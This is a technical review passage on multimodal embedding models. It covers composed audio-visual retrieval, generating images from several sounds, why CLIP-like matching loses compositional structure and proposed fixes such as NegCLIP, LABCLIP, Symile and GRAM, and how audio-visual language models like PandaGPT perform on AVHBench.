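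### Searching for a changed version of a clip

In composed retrieval, the query is a source clip and a text that describes how the target should differ, such as "the same street, but with birdsong instead of traffic". The text is an instruction about the clip, but adding the two embeddings ignores this difference in roles. Candidates therefore score higher if they resemble the source, which contains traffic, or the text, which mentions traffic.

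*OmniCVR* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a large benchmark of this kind for videos with sound. Some queries change mainly what is visible and others mainly what is audible, but most involve both. The researchers also gave VLM2Vec, an embedding model for images, video and text, explicit information about the sound. This extended model performed best, and the researchers conclude that current retrieval systems are fundamentally limited in reasoning about audio.

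#### Averaging against learned fusion

In *CoVA*, Han, Jang and Eom (2026) compared averaging, which ranks candidates the same way addition does, with networks that learn how to combine the inputs. They paired AudioCaps clips that look alike but sound different, or sound alike but look slightly different. Gemini then described each difference in terms of objects, actions, attributes and sound. People checked the 1,001 test queries.

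A frozen CLIP model encoded the frames and text, and a frozen audio classifier encoded the sound. The researchers trained two methods of combining the resulting vectors. In the first, attention updates each frame's vector with information from the sound before pooling. In the second, a small network takes the whole query as input and sets a weight for the clip and for each part of the text. The result is still a sum, but the weights can vary between queries.

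| Query | Sound with frames | Clip with text | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | – | 19.7% |
| Frames | – | – | 21.5% |
| Sound | – | – | 1.0% |
| Frames and text | – | Average | 28.8% |
| Frames, sound and text | Average | Average | 25.9% |
| Frames, sound and text | Average | Learned weights | 28.1% |
| Frames, sound and text | Attention | Average | 30.4% |
| Frames, sound and text | Attention | Learned weights | 31.4% |

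Averaging the frame and text embeddings worked much better than using either alone, so simple addition combines useful information. But including the sound embedding in the average lowered R@1 from 28.8% to 25.9%. Han and colleagues call the effect of adding sound a marginal improvement, although all four of their measures got slightly worse.

With both learned methods, R@1 rose to 31.4%. Attention added 3.3 to 4.5 points, while the learned weights added 1.0 to 2.2. This makes sense if the main difficulty is relating the sound to the frames, since a weight can only change how much the sound counts.

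However, the experiment probably exaggerates the weakness of addition in a joint embedding space. The audio classifier was not aligned with CLIP, so its vectors may have had little in common with CLIP's, and the attention network may have helped partly by translating between them. Sound also had a small role in the test, since leaving out the part of the text about sound lowered R@1 only from 31.4% to 30.7%, while leaving out the part about objects lowered it to 26.8%.

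Han and colleagues then trained the same attention and weighting networks on ImageBind's frozen encoders. That system reached an R@1 of 20.2%, compared with 27.2% for LanguageBind and 35.9% for a larger CLIP with the audio classifier. The encoders differ in many ways, but ImageBind's existing alignment between sound and images was not enough to give it an advantage.

#### OmniRet and its audio benchmark

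*Efficient and High-Fidelity Omni Modality Retrieval* (Huynh, Luong and Shrivastava, 2026) tests adding embeddings in spaces where the inputs were already aligned. Its Audio-Centric Multimodal benchmark includes a task whose source and target are both recordings. To build it, the researchers had Qwen2.5-Omni caption clips from VGGSound, chose pairs with similar but not identical captions, and had Gemini describe the change from one caption to the other in at most 20 words. The task has 1,292 source recordings and 4,251 candidates.

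The researchers also built their own model, OmniRet, which reduces a recording to 64 vectors and passes them through a language model together with the text. This lets the language model relate the instruction to the recording before pooling. OmniRet then pools the output by comparing it with learned reference points along 4,096 directions and keeping one difference per direction. In a smaller experiment on six tasks, this pooling method raised average recall to 50.2%, from 43.4% with last-token pooling.

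For the joint embedding models, Huynh and colleagues averaged the recording's embedding and the text's embedding. Random guessing would give an R@5 of about 0.1%.

| Method | R@5 |
|---|---|
| ImageBind, embeddings added | 7.3% |
| ViT-Lens, embeddings added | 10.1% |
| OmniBind, embeddings added | 15.6% |
| CLAP, embeddings added | 16.1% |
| OmniRet | 23.0% |
| Captions searched with a text embedding model | 44.6% |

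Adding embeddings works far better than guessing, but OmniRet does better. Huynh and colleagues attribute the aligned models' low scores to an inability to understand composed queries. Some of the gap must have other causes, because OmniRet has different encoders and was trained on composed queries for images and video. Scores also differ by a factor of two among the four models that used addition, so the quality of the embeddings matters as well as the method of combining them.

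The last method in the table joins the source recording's caption to the instruction and uses the combined text to search the candidates' captions. Its score is high partly because Gemini wrote each of the benchmark's instructions by comparing those same captions. Captions are much less useful for matching a sound to its video. On that task, the caption method had an R@5 of 3.3%, while ImageBind and OmniRet both reached 35.5%.

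People can solve the task by ear, at least with fewer options. Three annotators, given the source recording and the instruction, chose the right target from three recordings 87% of the time.

### Making one picture from several sounds

A search system only has to rank existing pictures, so a summed embedding can work even if it represents the inputs vaguely. An image generator has to determine what to draw. If it receives the average of the embeddings of a bark and a church bell, that vector doesn't specify whether it represents two things or one thing that resembles both.

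Singh, Singh and Raman (2026), in *Why Multi-Source Audio Fails to Compose*, studied this problem in AudioToken, which converts a sound into a vector and inserts this token into a text prompt in place of a word, as in "a photo of a [sound]". They report that merging several sounds into one token produces an averaged representation. They therefore gave each sound its own token, as in "a photo of a [first sound] and a [second sound]".

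Separate tokens also cause problems, because the generator often ignores all but one or draws the objects in the same place as an unclear mixture. Attention determines how strongly each token affects each part of the picture, so the researchers added a correction during the first 25 of the generator's 50 steps. The correction makes each sound's token strongly affect at least one region and discourages different tokens from affecting the same region.

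The main measure uses a CLIP classifier with 50 possible classes. If the prompt contains n sounds, the score is the share of their labels that appear among the classifier's top n guesses for the picture. Random guessing would score an average of 2% for one sound, 4% for two and 6% for three.

| System | One sound | Two sounds | Three sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioToken | 13.9% | 12.1% | 12.3% |
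| MACS, an earlier system for several sounds | 26.2% | 21.3% | 19.6% |
| New system with BEATs, no correction | 43.4% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| New system with BEATs and correction | 44.8% | 39.3% | 35.3% |
| New system with CLAP and correction | 59.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Singh and colleagues gave AudioToken separate tokens too, so these results don't measure the benefit of using them. The jump from 12.1% to 38.2% on two sounds more likely comes from differences in training. The released AudioToken model had learned 309 classes of sound, while the new system trained only on the 50 classes that the classifier chooses from. The correction added about one point or less on two and three sounds.

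Replacing BEATs with CLAP helped more. Singh and colleagues link this to CLAP's embeddings, which form tighter clusters for each kind of sound, with more distance between the clusters. But on IS3, which includes sounds from outside the 50 classes, the BEATs version scored 21.3% and the CLAP version 16.9%. The researchers suggest that CLAP may pull unfamiliar sounds towards familiar concepts.

Even with separate tokens, the best system's score fell from 59.0% with one sound to 37.0% with three, although the score expected by chance rose. The system also needs a separate recording of each sound, so it doesn't have to work out which parts of a mixture belong together. The prompt joins the sounds only with "and", so a user can combine a bark and a meow to request a dog and a cat, but can't specify that the dog is on the left and barking while the cat stays quiet.

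## Why does matching lose structure?

Embedding models usually recognise the things in a scene, but they often confuse scenes that contain the same things in a different arrangement. Researchers have offered four main explanations. Training may not reward a model for learning arrangements. The encoders may learn arrangements but represent them in ways that a similarity score can't compare across modalities. Losses that compare two modalities at a time may miss facts that depend on three. Finally, a single vector compared by a dot product may be unable to represent arrangements. More than one explanation could be true, but each suggests a different fix, and how well that fix works is evidence for or against the explanation.

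### Training that doesn't reward structure

The contrastive loss trains a model to pick the right partner from a batch of mostly unrelated inputs. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how much structure this kind of task requires. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard retrieval datasets. In a separate test, they cut each picture into as many as nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models lost only a little retrieval accuracy. A model that can find the right picture without using word order can also reach a low contrastive loss without it, so training on such data does little to teach it word order.

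To fix this, they added hard negatives to the training batches. For each caption, they made a false one by swapping words or phrases of the same type. A caption about a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water might become one about a zebra eating grass and a horse drinking water. They also added pictures that closely resembled those already in the batch. With N pictures, the model must pick each picture's caption from 2N candidates, half of them altered. When it picks a picture for each caption, it uses only the real captions, because an altered caption has no matching picture.

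Adding captions with the same words in a different order raises the loss of a model that ignores word order. For example, suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.5 to its own caption and 0 to two unrelated captions, and the temperature is 0.1. The true caption gets a probability of 0.99, and the loss is 0.01. Now add a reordered version of each caption. If the model ignores word order, the reordered version of the true caption also has a similarity of 0.5. The probability of the true caption falls to 0.49, and the loss rises to 0.71. A model that can't distinguish the two captions can never get this loss below log 2, or 0.69.

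Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in this way on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and called the result NegCLIP. Accuracy on ARO's test of relations rose from 63% to 81%, and on its test of attributes from 62% to 71%. When the model had to pick the original COCO caption over four reordered versions of it, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. Performance on ordinary classification and retrieval did not fall substantially.

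#### Learning to spot an edited caption

These gains may overstate what NegCLIP learned, because every altered caption in its training was wrong. A model can therefore lower its loss by detecting signs of editing, without checking the picture. Hsieh and colleagues found a clear case of this when they fine-tuned CLIP on captions with negation words inserted. The model's accuracy on new captions of that type reached 99.5%, compared with 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps was no better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

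Part of NegCLIP's improvement comes from fine-tuning on COCO, even without altered captions. On SugarCrepe's swaps, CLIP scored 63.3% before fine-tuning and 70.8% after fine-tuning on COCO with the original captions. NegCLIP, which adds altered captions, scored 75.3%, so those captions account for only 4.5 of the 12 points gained.

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for edit detection more directly. They added hard positives, which are captions with a small change that keeps the meaning. If the true caption is "brown grass", then "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive. A model passes their stricter test if it ranks both true captions above the false one. It counts as brittle on an item if it ranks one true caption above the false one and the other below. These are the results for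 captions with a word or phrase replaced:

| Model | Original caption beats the false one | Both true captions beat it | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Chance | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

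DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives and on captions expanded by a language model, is the clearest example of edit detection. It beat CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by only two on the stricter one. Its average similarity was 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the false ones and 0.131 for the hard positives, so it scored correct rewordings slightly lower than false captions.

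NegCLIP's results are more mixed. Its score drops from the first column to the second, but guessing would produce the same drop, so this alone isn't evidence of a problem. NegCLIP also still beats CLIP on the stricter test, so it must have learned something about meaning. But when the edit swaps phrases instead of replacing them, NegCLIP is brittle on 26.4% of items, compared with 21.7% for CLIP.

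Kamath and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP with one hard positive and one hard negative for each COCO caption. This model had the best combination of accuracy and low brittleness on replacements. Training on one type of edit didn't make the model more robust to the other, so developers would probably need to train on examples of each type of edit they care about.

Negation is harder to teach this way. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that many pictures can match a caption such as "a street with no dog", but training treats only one as correct. It also finds that fine-tuning on artificial negations made some models associate captions with unrelated pictures.

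CompA-CLAP is the closest audio equivalent of NegCLIP. Its group score on the order of sounds is above chance, and detecting edited captions can't explain this, because every caption in that test correctly describes one of the recordings.

### Structure that the similarity score can't use

Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's encoders had already learned much of the missing structure before any training on hard negatives. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on frozen embeddings. Each probe predicted the attribute of one kind of object, such as the colour of the cube in a scene with a cube and a sphere. The test scenes contained combinations that were absent from the probes' training data.

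On three datasets of computer-generated scenes, the probes were 95% to 99% accurate with image embeddings and 99% to 100% accurate with text embeddings. But CLIP was close to chance at choosing between the true caption and one with the attributes swapped.

On two of the collections, 50% is a fairer baseline than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing among eight attributes, because a probe that could detect which two colours were present, but not which object had which, would be right about half the time. The researchers also trained encoders only to list the attributes in a scene. Probes on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for text, well below the results for CLIP.

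In another experiment, the probe had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The colours and shapes present would be the same with or without the red sphere. The probe was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of pictures with captions stayed at chance.

#### How a linear map can help

Both encoders can represent which colour belongs to which object and still fail to match, if they use different directions to do so. Here is a simplified example with three numbers per embedding:

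| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Picture of a red cube and a blue sphere | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Picture of a blue cube and a red sphere | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| "Red cube and blue sphere" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| "Blue cube and red sphere" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |

The first number in each embedding represents what the scene contains. The picture encoder uses the second number for the pairing of colours and shapes, and the text encoder uses the third. A probe can read the pairing perfectly from either modality, but every picture has a similarity of 0.64 to every caption. Moving the third number of each text embedding into second place raises the similarity of correct pairs to 1 and lowers that of wrong pairs to 0.28.

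LABCLIP, the repair that Koishigarina and colleagues propose, learns this kind of rearrangement. It multiplies each text embedding t by a matrix A before comparing it with the image embedding i, so the score changes from i·t to i·At. The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves embeddings unchanged, and is then adjusted by contrastive training with swapped captions while both encoders stay frozen.

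| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomised) | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% | 81% |
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 74% | 75% |

In the last three rows, the fully fine-tuned model is NegCLIP. The results on artificial scenes are the strongest evidence for misalignment, because a linear map can't add information that the embeddings lack. The cosine similarity between the directions that the image probes and text probes had learned was between 0.09 and 0.20 before the map and between 0.65 and 0.78 after it.

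The gains on photographs are less clear. LABCLIP was trained on COCO, and ordinary fine-tuning on COCO also improves SugarCrepe scores. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the map on a different collection of web images, it reached only 68% on the swaps. The map could also have learned to detect edited captions. Image embeddings have an average direction m, and the term m·At depends only on the caption, so training could lower the score of any caption that sounds unnatural. Detecting edited captions can't explain the results on artificial scenes, where both captions are equally natural.

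LABCLIP takes little compute to train and works with image embeddings that a search system has already stored. Its main drawback is slightly lower accuracy in classifying single objects, including on ImageNet. This may be because a map trained to separate pairings gives less weight to object identity.

#### Would this work for sound?

Koishigarina and colleagues tested only images and text, but their method would be easy to adapt to audio. Researchers could train probes on ImageBind's or CLAP's audio embeddings to tell a bark followed by a meow from a meow followed by a bark, then test them on new recordings. If the probes succeeded but matching with captions failed, a linear map might improve the matching. If the probes failed, the encoder would probably need retraining.

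The result for audio may not be the same as for images. ImageBind's audio encoder learned from frozen image vectors that contain little information about the order of sounds. ReasonAudio reports a gap between an embedding model and the generative model it came from, but this doesn't settle the question.

#### The modality gap

Image and text embeddings also tend to occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, so even a picture and its own caption can be quite far apart. Researchers call this the modality gap. Koishigarina and colleagues cite evidence that the gap arises because pictures contain more information than their captions, so the gap itself may not be the cause of poor matching.

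Closing the gap would not necessarily help with composition. The simplest way to close it is to add the same vector g to every text embedding, which changes the similarity from i·t to i·t + i·g. For a given picture, the extra term i·g is the same for every caption, so the ranking of captions does not change. With two pictures and two captions, the correct pairings gain as much in total as the wrong ones. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards could change this slightly, but the shift itself adds no information about arrangement. LABCLIP's matrix can change the ranking because it affects different directions differently.

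### Facts that only appear in three modalities together

Comparing modalities two at a time cannot reveal some relations. *Contrasting with Symile* (Saporta, Puli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with exclusive or (XOR). Let a and b be the results of two fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let c be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

The test suggested earlier, with films of a black dog and a white dog, follows the same pattern:

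| Which dog barks first (a) | Which bark comes first (b) | Which dog has the deeper bark (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | Deep (0) | Black (0) |
| Black (0) | High (1) | White (1) |
| White (1) | Deep (0) | White (1) |
| White (1) | High (1) | Black (0) |

If all four cases are equally likely, knowing one column doesn't help predict another, so the mutual information between any two columns is zero. But any two columns together determine the third. Each column contains one bit, which makes three bits when the columns are counted separately. The whole table contains only two bits, because it has four equally likely cases. The difference, one bit, is called the total correlation.

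A loss that compares modalities in pairs provides no training signal here. When Saporta and colleagues trained a model with such a loss to predict b from a and c, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. A score that adds up pairwise similarities also can't separate true combinations from false ones, because both contain the same pairs.

ImageBind's training uses even fewer comparisons because it leaves out the pairs that don't include an image.

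#### Symile: multiplying three vectors

Symile, the method that Saporta and colleagues propose, scores three embeddings together. It multiplies their first entries, then their second entries and so on, and adds up the products:

score = Σ_d x_d · y_d · z_d

One number per input is enough for the XOR case. If +1 stands for 0 and −1 stands for 1, the product of the three numbers is +1 for every true combination and −1 for every false one. But the sum of the three pairwise products is 3 for both the true combination 0, 0, 0 and the false combination 1, 1, 1.

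Symile puts this score into a loss similar to InfoNCE, in which the model must pick the true triple from a batch. Minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the total correlation, so training rewards information shared by all three inputs as well as by pairs of them.

Search remains fast. To find a picture from a recording and a text, a system multiplies their embeddings entry by entry and compares the result with the stored picture embeddings by dot product. This differs from adding the embeddings only in that multiplication lets one input change how much each entry of the other contributes to the score.

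To test this on real inputs, the researchers built a dataset in which each item has a spoken sentence, a picture and a list of words in different languages. One of the words names the picture's subject in the language of the recording. The model has to identify the spoken language, find the word in that language and choose a picture of the right kind from 1,000 classes.

| Number of languages and words | Symile | Pairwise training |
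|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.9% | 47.3% |
| 5 | 91.9% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 9.4% |

The pairwise model can narrow the choice to the words in the list, but it can't use the recording to decide between them. Its accuracy is therefore just below one in two with two languages, one in five with five, and one in ten with ten. Symile still reached 90.6% on the two-language version when only one training item in eight had all three inputs.

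The dataset is built so that neither clue is useful on its own, which is rare in real-world data. On hospital data, where the task was to pick a patient's chest X-ray from ten using a heart recording and blood tests, Symile scored 43.5% and pairwise training scored 38.7%. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that Symile may need more data when only pairwise information matters.

Symile also can't solve every problem of arrangement. Matching "red cube and blue sphere" with a picture involves only two modalities, and for two modalities total correlation is the same as mutual information. If the triples in a batch contain different things, the model can still tell most of them apart without learning how the things are related. To learn which of two dogs barked, it would probably need batches that include the same dogs and barks in other combinations.

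#### GRAM: measuring a volume

GRAM, from Cicchetti and colleagues, replaces cosine similarity with a volume. Three vectors form the edges of a slanted box, which gets flatter as they line up. For vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosines x, y and z, its volume is

V = √(1 + 2xyz − x² − y² − z²)

The volume is 0.17 if all three cosines are 0.9, and 0.89 if they are all 0.3. The contrastive loss rewards small volumes for matching triples and large volumes for mismatched ones. The formula extends to more than three modalities.

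The aim is to align all the modalities with each other and not only with an anchor, but a small volume doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the vectors for a caption and a recording are at right angles, and the video's vector is halfway between them. The caption and the recording have a cosine similarity of 0, and each has a similarity of 0.71 with the video, yet the volume is 0, the best possible score. The volume also stays the same if one vector reverses direction.

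GRAM can in principle handle XOR because the formula multiplies the three cosines. For example, if every cosine is 0.25 or −0.25, the signs can be chosen so that true combinations have a volume of 0.88 and false ones 0.92. But Cicchetti and colleagues tested GRAM on ordinary retrieval and classification, which don't show whether it learns such relations in practice.

The GRAM model is an existing model, VAST, trained further on 150,000 clips. For text-to-video search on MSR-VTT, R@1 rose from 49.3% to 54.2%. On AudioCaps, where the targets included both sound and video, R@1 rose only from 32.1% to 33.2%, but R@10 rose from 65.4% to 75.3%. The extra training and a second loss could account for some of these gains. On MSR-VTT, GRAM scored 52.8% without the soundtrack, so sound added just 1.4 points. *FoleyGRAM* (2025) used encoders aligned with GRAM to generate sound for videos, but that task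 doesn't test relations either.

### Is one vector enough?

The repairs so far still represent each input with one vector, as CLIP does. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that if a CLIP-like space correctly represents which objects are in a picture, it can't also correctly represent which attributes belong to which objects, where the objects are, or negation.

The argument about attributes has three steps:

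1. The vector for a picture of a cube and a sphere should be as close as possible to "cube" and "sphere" and as far as possible from every other concept. If the vectors for all concepts add up to roughly zero, the best choice is the sum of the cube and sphere vectors, scaled to length 1.
2. An attribute should change an object's vector only a little, because a red cube is still a cube. The vector for a red cube is therefore the cube vector plus a small amount of "red". If "red" is equally close to cubes and spheres, the amount is the same for both.
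3. A red cube with a blue sphere then gives cube + red + sphere + blue. A blue cube with a red sphere gives the same sum, so the two pictures have identical vectors.

For negation, they derive that the vector for "not a dog" must point in exactly the opposite direction from the vector for "a dog". But reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged. "Not a dog" and "not a cat" would therefore be only as similar as "a dog" and "a cat", although the negative descriptions have far more in common, since both fit almost everything.

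#### The conflict with LABCLIP

Kang and colleagues conclude that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't give the space all the properties it needs. The LABCLIP paper's results seem to contradict this. LABCLIP re-projects the text embeddings, and it chose the right caption at least 94% of the time on artificial scenes. The fully fine-tuned model, which also used one vector per input, scored 100%.

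The conflict comes from the first step of the proof, which requires a picture to be as close as possible to the concepts it contains, such as "cube" and "sphere", so its embedding can't represent anything else. Recognising the objects only requires the picture to be closer to those concepts than to others. In the example with three numbers, the first number represented the contents and another the pairing. Including the pairing makes each picture match its objects slightly less closely than it could, but it can still match them more closely than anything else.

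CLIP's actual embeddings don't fit the proof's result either. If the two pictures had identical vectors, no probe could tell them apart, but Koishigarina and colleagues' probes did so easily. Kang and colleagues report that their result holds under small random changes to the attribute vectors, but this doesn't cover a component that depends systematically on the pairing. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) notes that CLIP's space is uneven and clustered, so its concept vectors may not cancel out as the proof assumes.

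The proof therefore applies to an idealised space in which vectors simply add up. It explains well why a model that behaves this way confuses attributes, but it doesn't show that one vector can never represent them. There may still be a practical limit, since the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, and LABCLIP lost some accuracy in recognising single objects.

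#### How many result lists can a space produce?

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a different kind of limit. Suppose a collection has n items, and for every possible set of k items there must be some query that ranks exactly those items at the top. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring item in the set must beat every other item by a margin of at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

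d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The proof shows that the queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points can be that far apart in a space with few dimensions.

With a margin of 0.2 and a million items, returning every possible pair requires at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 at least 425, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296. A smaller margin lowers these minimums. With a margin of 0.02, the minimum for sets of 100 is 221.

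These are lower bounds, so Weller and colleagues also measured how many dimensions are needed in the best case. They adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, without an encoder. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions could produce every pair from about four million items.

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a text dataset with documents such as "Jon likes apples" and queries such as "who likes apples?". In a version with only 46 documents, each query has two correct answers, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair. Vectors fitted directly to the answers need just 12 dimensions to get every query right. But even the best embedding model, with thousands of dimensions, found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results. Training on similar examples barely helped. The dimension limit can't explain that failure, and they suggest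 that the models have other weaknesses.

The theorem limits how many different result lists embeddings of any modality can produce, but it does not address attribute binding. A search engine for sounds could reach this limit if users freely combined many conditions. Distinguishing two arrangements of a dog and a cat takes far fewer dimensions, possibly only one extra direction.

### Keeping more than one vector

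Kang and colleagues' fix keeps the vectors that CLIP computes for each word and each image patch. It calculates the cosine similarity between every word and every patch, and a small neural network learns to turn the resulting grid into a single score. Words such as "left of" have no visible counterpart, so the method replaces their rows in the grid with fixed random values. The network can then learn which pattern of matches goes with each of these words.

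| Test | CLIP | Grid of similarities | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind (attributes) | 20.2% | 39.9% | 25% |
| What's Up (positions) | 30.5% | 63.7% | 25% |
| NegBench (negation) | 41.5% | 48.6% | 25% |

The network trained on about 20,000 examples. The gain on positions is especially large. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP of the same size trained on hard negatives, scored only 33.2% on that test. But the grid method's accuracy on attributes is still low. On SugarCrepe's object swaps, which have longer and more natural captions, a version of the method that used a language model to identify phrases like "left of" reached 63.8%, compared with 60.2% for CLIP.

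Multi-vector matching is a simpler and more common approach. Like DenseAV, it finds the best match in the candidate for each vector in the query, then adds up the similarities. On LIMIT, a multi-vector text model did much better than the single-vector models but was far from solving the task.

Using more vectors doesn't automatically preserve structure. Suppose a caption has one vector each for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere", and each depends only on the word itself. Swapping the colours leaves the same four vectors with the same best matches, so the score doesn't change. The method can tell the two captions apart only if the encoder gives "red" a different vector in "red cube" than in "red sphere", and likewise for the image patches. SceneBind's object slots avoid part of this problem by keeping each object's content and location together.

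Keeping all the patch vectors also takes more storage. ImageBind's audio encoder produces 228 of them for two seconds of sound, so storing each at the size of the final embedding would take 228 times as much space as storing that embedding alone.

Reranking avoids most of this loss by having a slower model compare the query in full with a short list of results from an embedding model. When Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 queries from the small version of LIMIT at once, it answered every query correctly. LIMIT uses simple text statements, so this result doesn't show how well a reranker would identify which dog barked.

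The short list should include both arrangements of a scene, since they contain the same things. Negation is harder, because an embedding model tends to give high scores to recordings that contain the excluded sound. A search for rain without thunder could fill the short list with recordings of thunderstorms, and a reranker can't recover a recording that isn't on the list.

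## Do language models that take in sound and video reason about both?

Some language models accept sound and video and answer questions about them in text. Like a reranker, such a model processes the question and the clip together instead of comparing separate embeddings of each. In ReasonAudio's small comparison, a generative model did better than the embedding model built from it, but the test used only sound.

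What a language model can work out about a scene depends on the information it receives. Two systems from 2023 gave the model ImageBind's final embeddings, while current systems give it long sequences that represent each moment of sound and each part of a frame separately.

### ImageBind's vectors in a language model

*PandaGPT* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2023) connects ImageBind to Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. A learned matrix converts ImageBind's image vector into a form that Vicuna can process alongside the words of a question. Su and colleagues trained only this matrix and some small additions to Vicuna, on 160,000 examples of instructions and answers about images.

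PandaGPT's training included no sound. When a user asks about a recording, Vicuna receives ImageBind's audio vector in place of an image vector. If the vector for a bark is close enough to the vectors for dog pictures, Vicuna should respond as if it had received a picture of a dog. Girdhar and colleagues had already shown that a text encoder trained with images could classify ImageBind's audio vectors. PandaGPT is a harder test of the same alignment, because a language model has to interpret the vector and write about it.

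Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ImageBind-LLM*, made the same substitution with LLaMA, the model from which Vicuna was developed. A small network converts the image vector into a new vector v, which the system adds to the vector w of every word in every layer:

w + g·v

The number g starts at 0, so the image has no effect at first, and training then adjusts it.

ImageBind's audio vectors differ somewhat from its image vectors, even when they represent the same thing. To reduce the mismatch, Han and colleagues search a large store of image vectors for those closest to a given audio vector, and mix them into it. For a bark, the closest images are probably of dogs. Mixing them in may help LLaMA recognise the animal, but it dilutes any information the audio vector contained about that particular bark.

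Both systems combine a picture and a sound by adding their vectors, which can hide whether something was seen or heard. If the alignment were perfect, a bark would have the same vector as a photo of a dog, and a meow the same vector as a photo of a cat. A dog photo plus a meow would then give the same sum as a cat photo plus a bark. In practice, audio and image vectors still differ in ways that can help distinguish the two cases, but better alignment reduces those differences.

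Two of Su and colleagues' examples may show this confusion. Each adds a sound recording to a video of a couple taking a stroll. PandaGPT described people with umbrellas on a street at night when the recording was of thunder and rain, and a beach when it was of ocean waves. If both examples used the same video, at least one of these settings came from the sound.

Passing a single vector also seems to limit how much information about a picture reaches the language model. On one test of reading words in images, ImageBind-LLM and PandaGPT, which each pass one vector, scored 13.9% and 5.3%, while InstructBLIP, which passes 32, scored 83.9%. Han and colleagues attribute the low scores to the single vector, but that can't be the only reason, because LLaVA passes 257 vectors and scored only 31.6%.

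### Does the alignment carry over to sound?

Su and colleagues and Han and colleagues showed only selected examples with sound. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *AVHBench*, provided scores for both systems. Their benchmark has 5,302 yes-or-no questions of three types:

- **Is it visible?** The object or event makes a sound but may be out of view.
- **Is it making a sound?** The object is in view but may be silent.
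- **Do the sound and picture match?** In half of the clips, the soundtrack comes from another video.

The correct answer is yes for half of the questions, so guessing gives 50%. Kim and colleagues also repeated the questions about visibility with only the picture, and the questions about sound with only the sound. For comparison, they tested PLLaVA, a language model that takes video but no sound, and LTU, which takes sound but no video.

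| Model | Visible? Both inputs | Visible? Picture alone | Making a sound? Both inputs | Making a sound? Sound alone | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 58.5% | 65.0% | 61.3% | 64.1% | 51.2% |
| ImageBind-LLM | 50.3% | 52.6% | 50.0% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| PLLaVA | – | 81.5% | – | – | – |
| LTU | – | – | – | 67.2% | – |

PandaGPT scored 64.1% from sound alone, which is good evidence that some of the alignment carries over to sound. Its language model had never trained on sound, yet it came within about three points of LTU. It trailed PLLaVA by much more on pictures, which it had trained on.

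ImageBind-LLM's scores are weaker evidence about alignment because it answered yes to nearly everything. Even with the picture alone, it answered yes to 82.2% of questions, although it had trained on images. When Kim and colleagues replaced the sound and picture with written descriptions, its accuracy rose to only 54.3% for visibility and 57.8% for sound. Much of its difficulty must therefore come from answering the questions rather than interpreting audio vectors.

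PandaGPT did worse with both inputs than with the relevant one alone, and it was close to chance at judging whether they matched. The matching task should be fairly easy, since the wrong soundtracks come from randomly chosen videos. ImageBind ranks the right recording first for about half of the videos in AudioCaps, one of the sources of AVHBench's clips. Its vectors therefore contain plenty of information about which sounds and pictures go together, but PandaGPT wasn't trained to compare the two.

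Training on such questions helps with some tasks much more than others. Kim and colleagues trained another model, Video-LLaMA, to interpret sound better and then fine-tuned it on 87,624 automatically generated questions. Its accuracy rose from 50.1% to 83.9% on questions about what was visible and from 50.2% to 77.3% on questions about what could be heard, but only from 50.0% to 55.6% on judging whether the sound and video matched.

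### Keeping the full sequences

*A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models that accept sound usually have a projector, which converts the encoder's sequence of vectors to the form the language model uses. Unlike PandaGPT, current audio-visual models don't first reduce the sound or the video to one vector.

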